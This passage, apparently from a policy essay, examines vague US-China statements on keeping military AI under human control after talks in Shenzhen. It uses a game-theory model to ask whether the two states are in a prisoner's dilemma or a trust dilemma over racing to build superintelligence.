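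The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

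None of these statements limits what either country may build. A state could involve people in every military decision and still race to build ASI. "Human control" might also mean only that an officer approves whatever the AI recommends, and nobody has announced any inspections that would reveal this.

Vague promises are weak evidence of restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state that intends to race gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races too, so it has a reason to promise restraint in the hope that its rival believes it. Katzke and Futerman call a public statement a relatively weak form of commitment, because a state that breaks it loses little except credibility. A specific written promise would at least make it clear when a state had broken it.

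Both countries keep developing more capable AI, but they would do so in a prisoner's dilemma or in a trust dilemma where they didn't trust each other, so their conduct doesn't show which game they are in. A better test would be for one state to offer to stop if the other did too, with inspections. In a trust dilemma, both states should want to accept if they think the inspections would work, whereas a state in a prisoner's dilemma would accept only if it expected to cheat or feared being caught. Amodei said in December that he would back a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze, which is roughly such an offer, but he can commit only Anthropic. As far as the public record shows, neither Trump nor Xi has made one.
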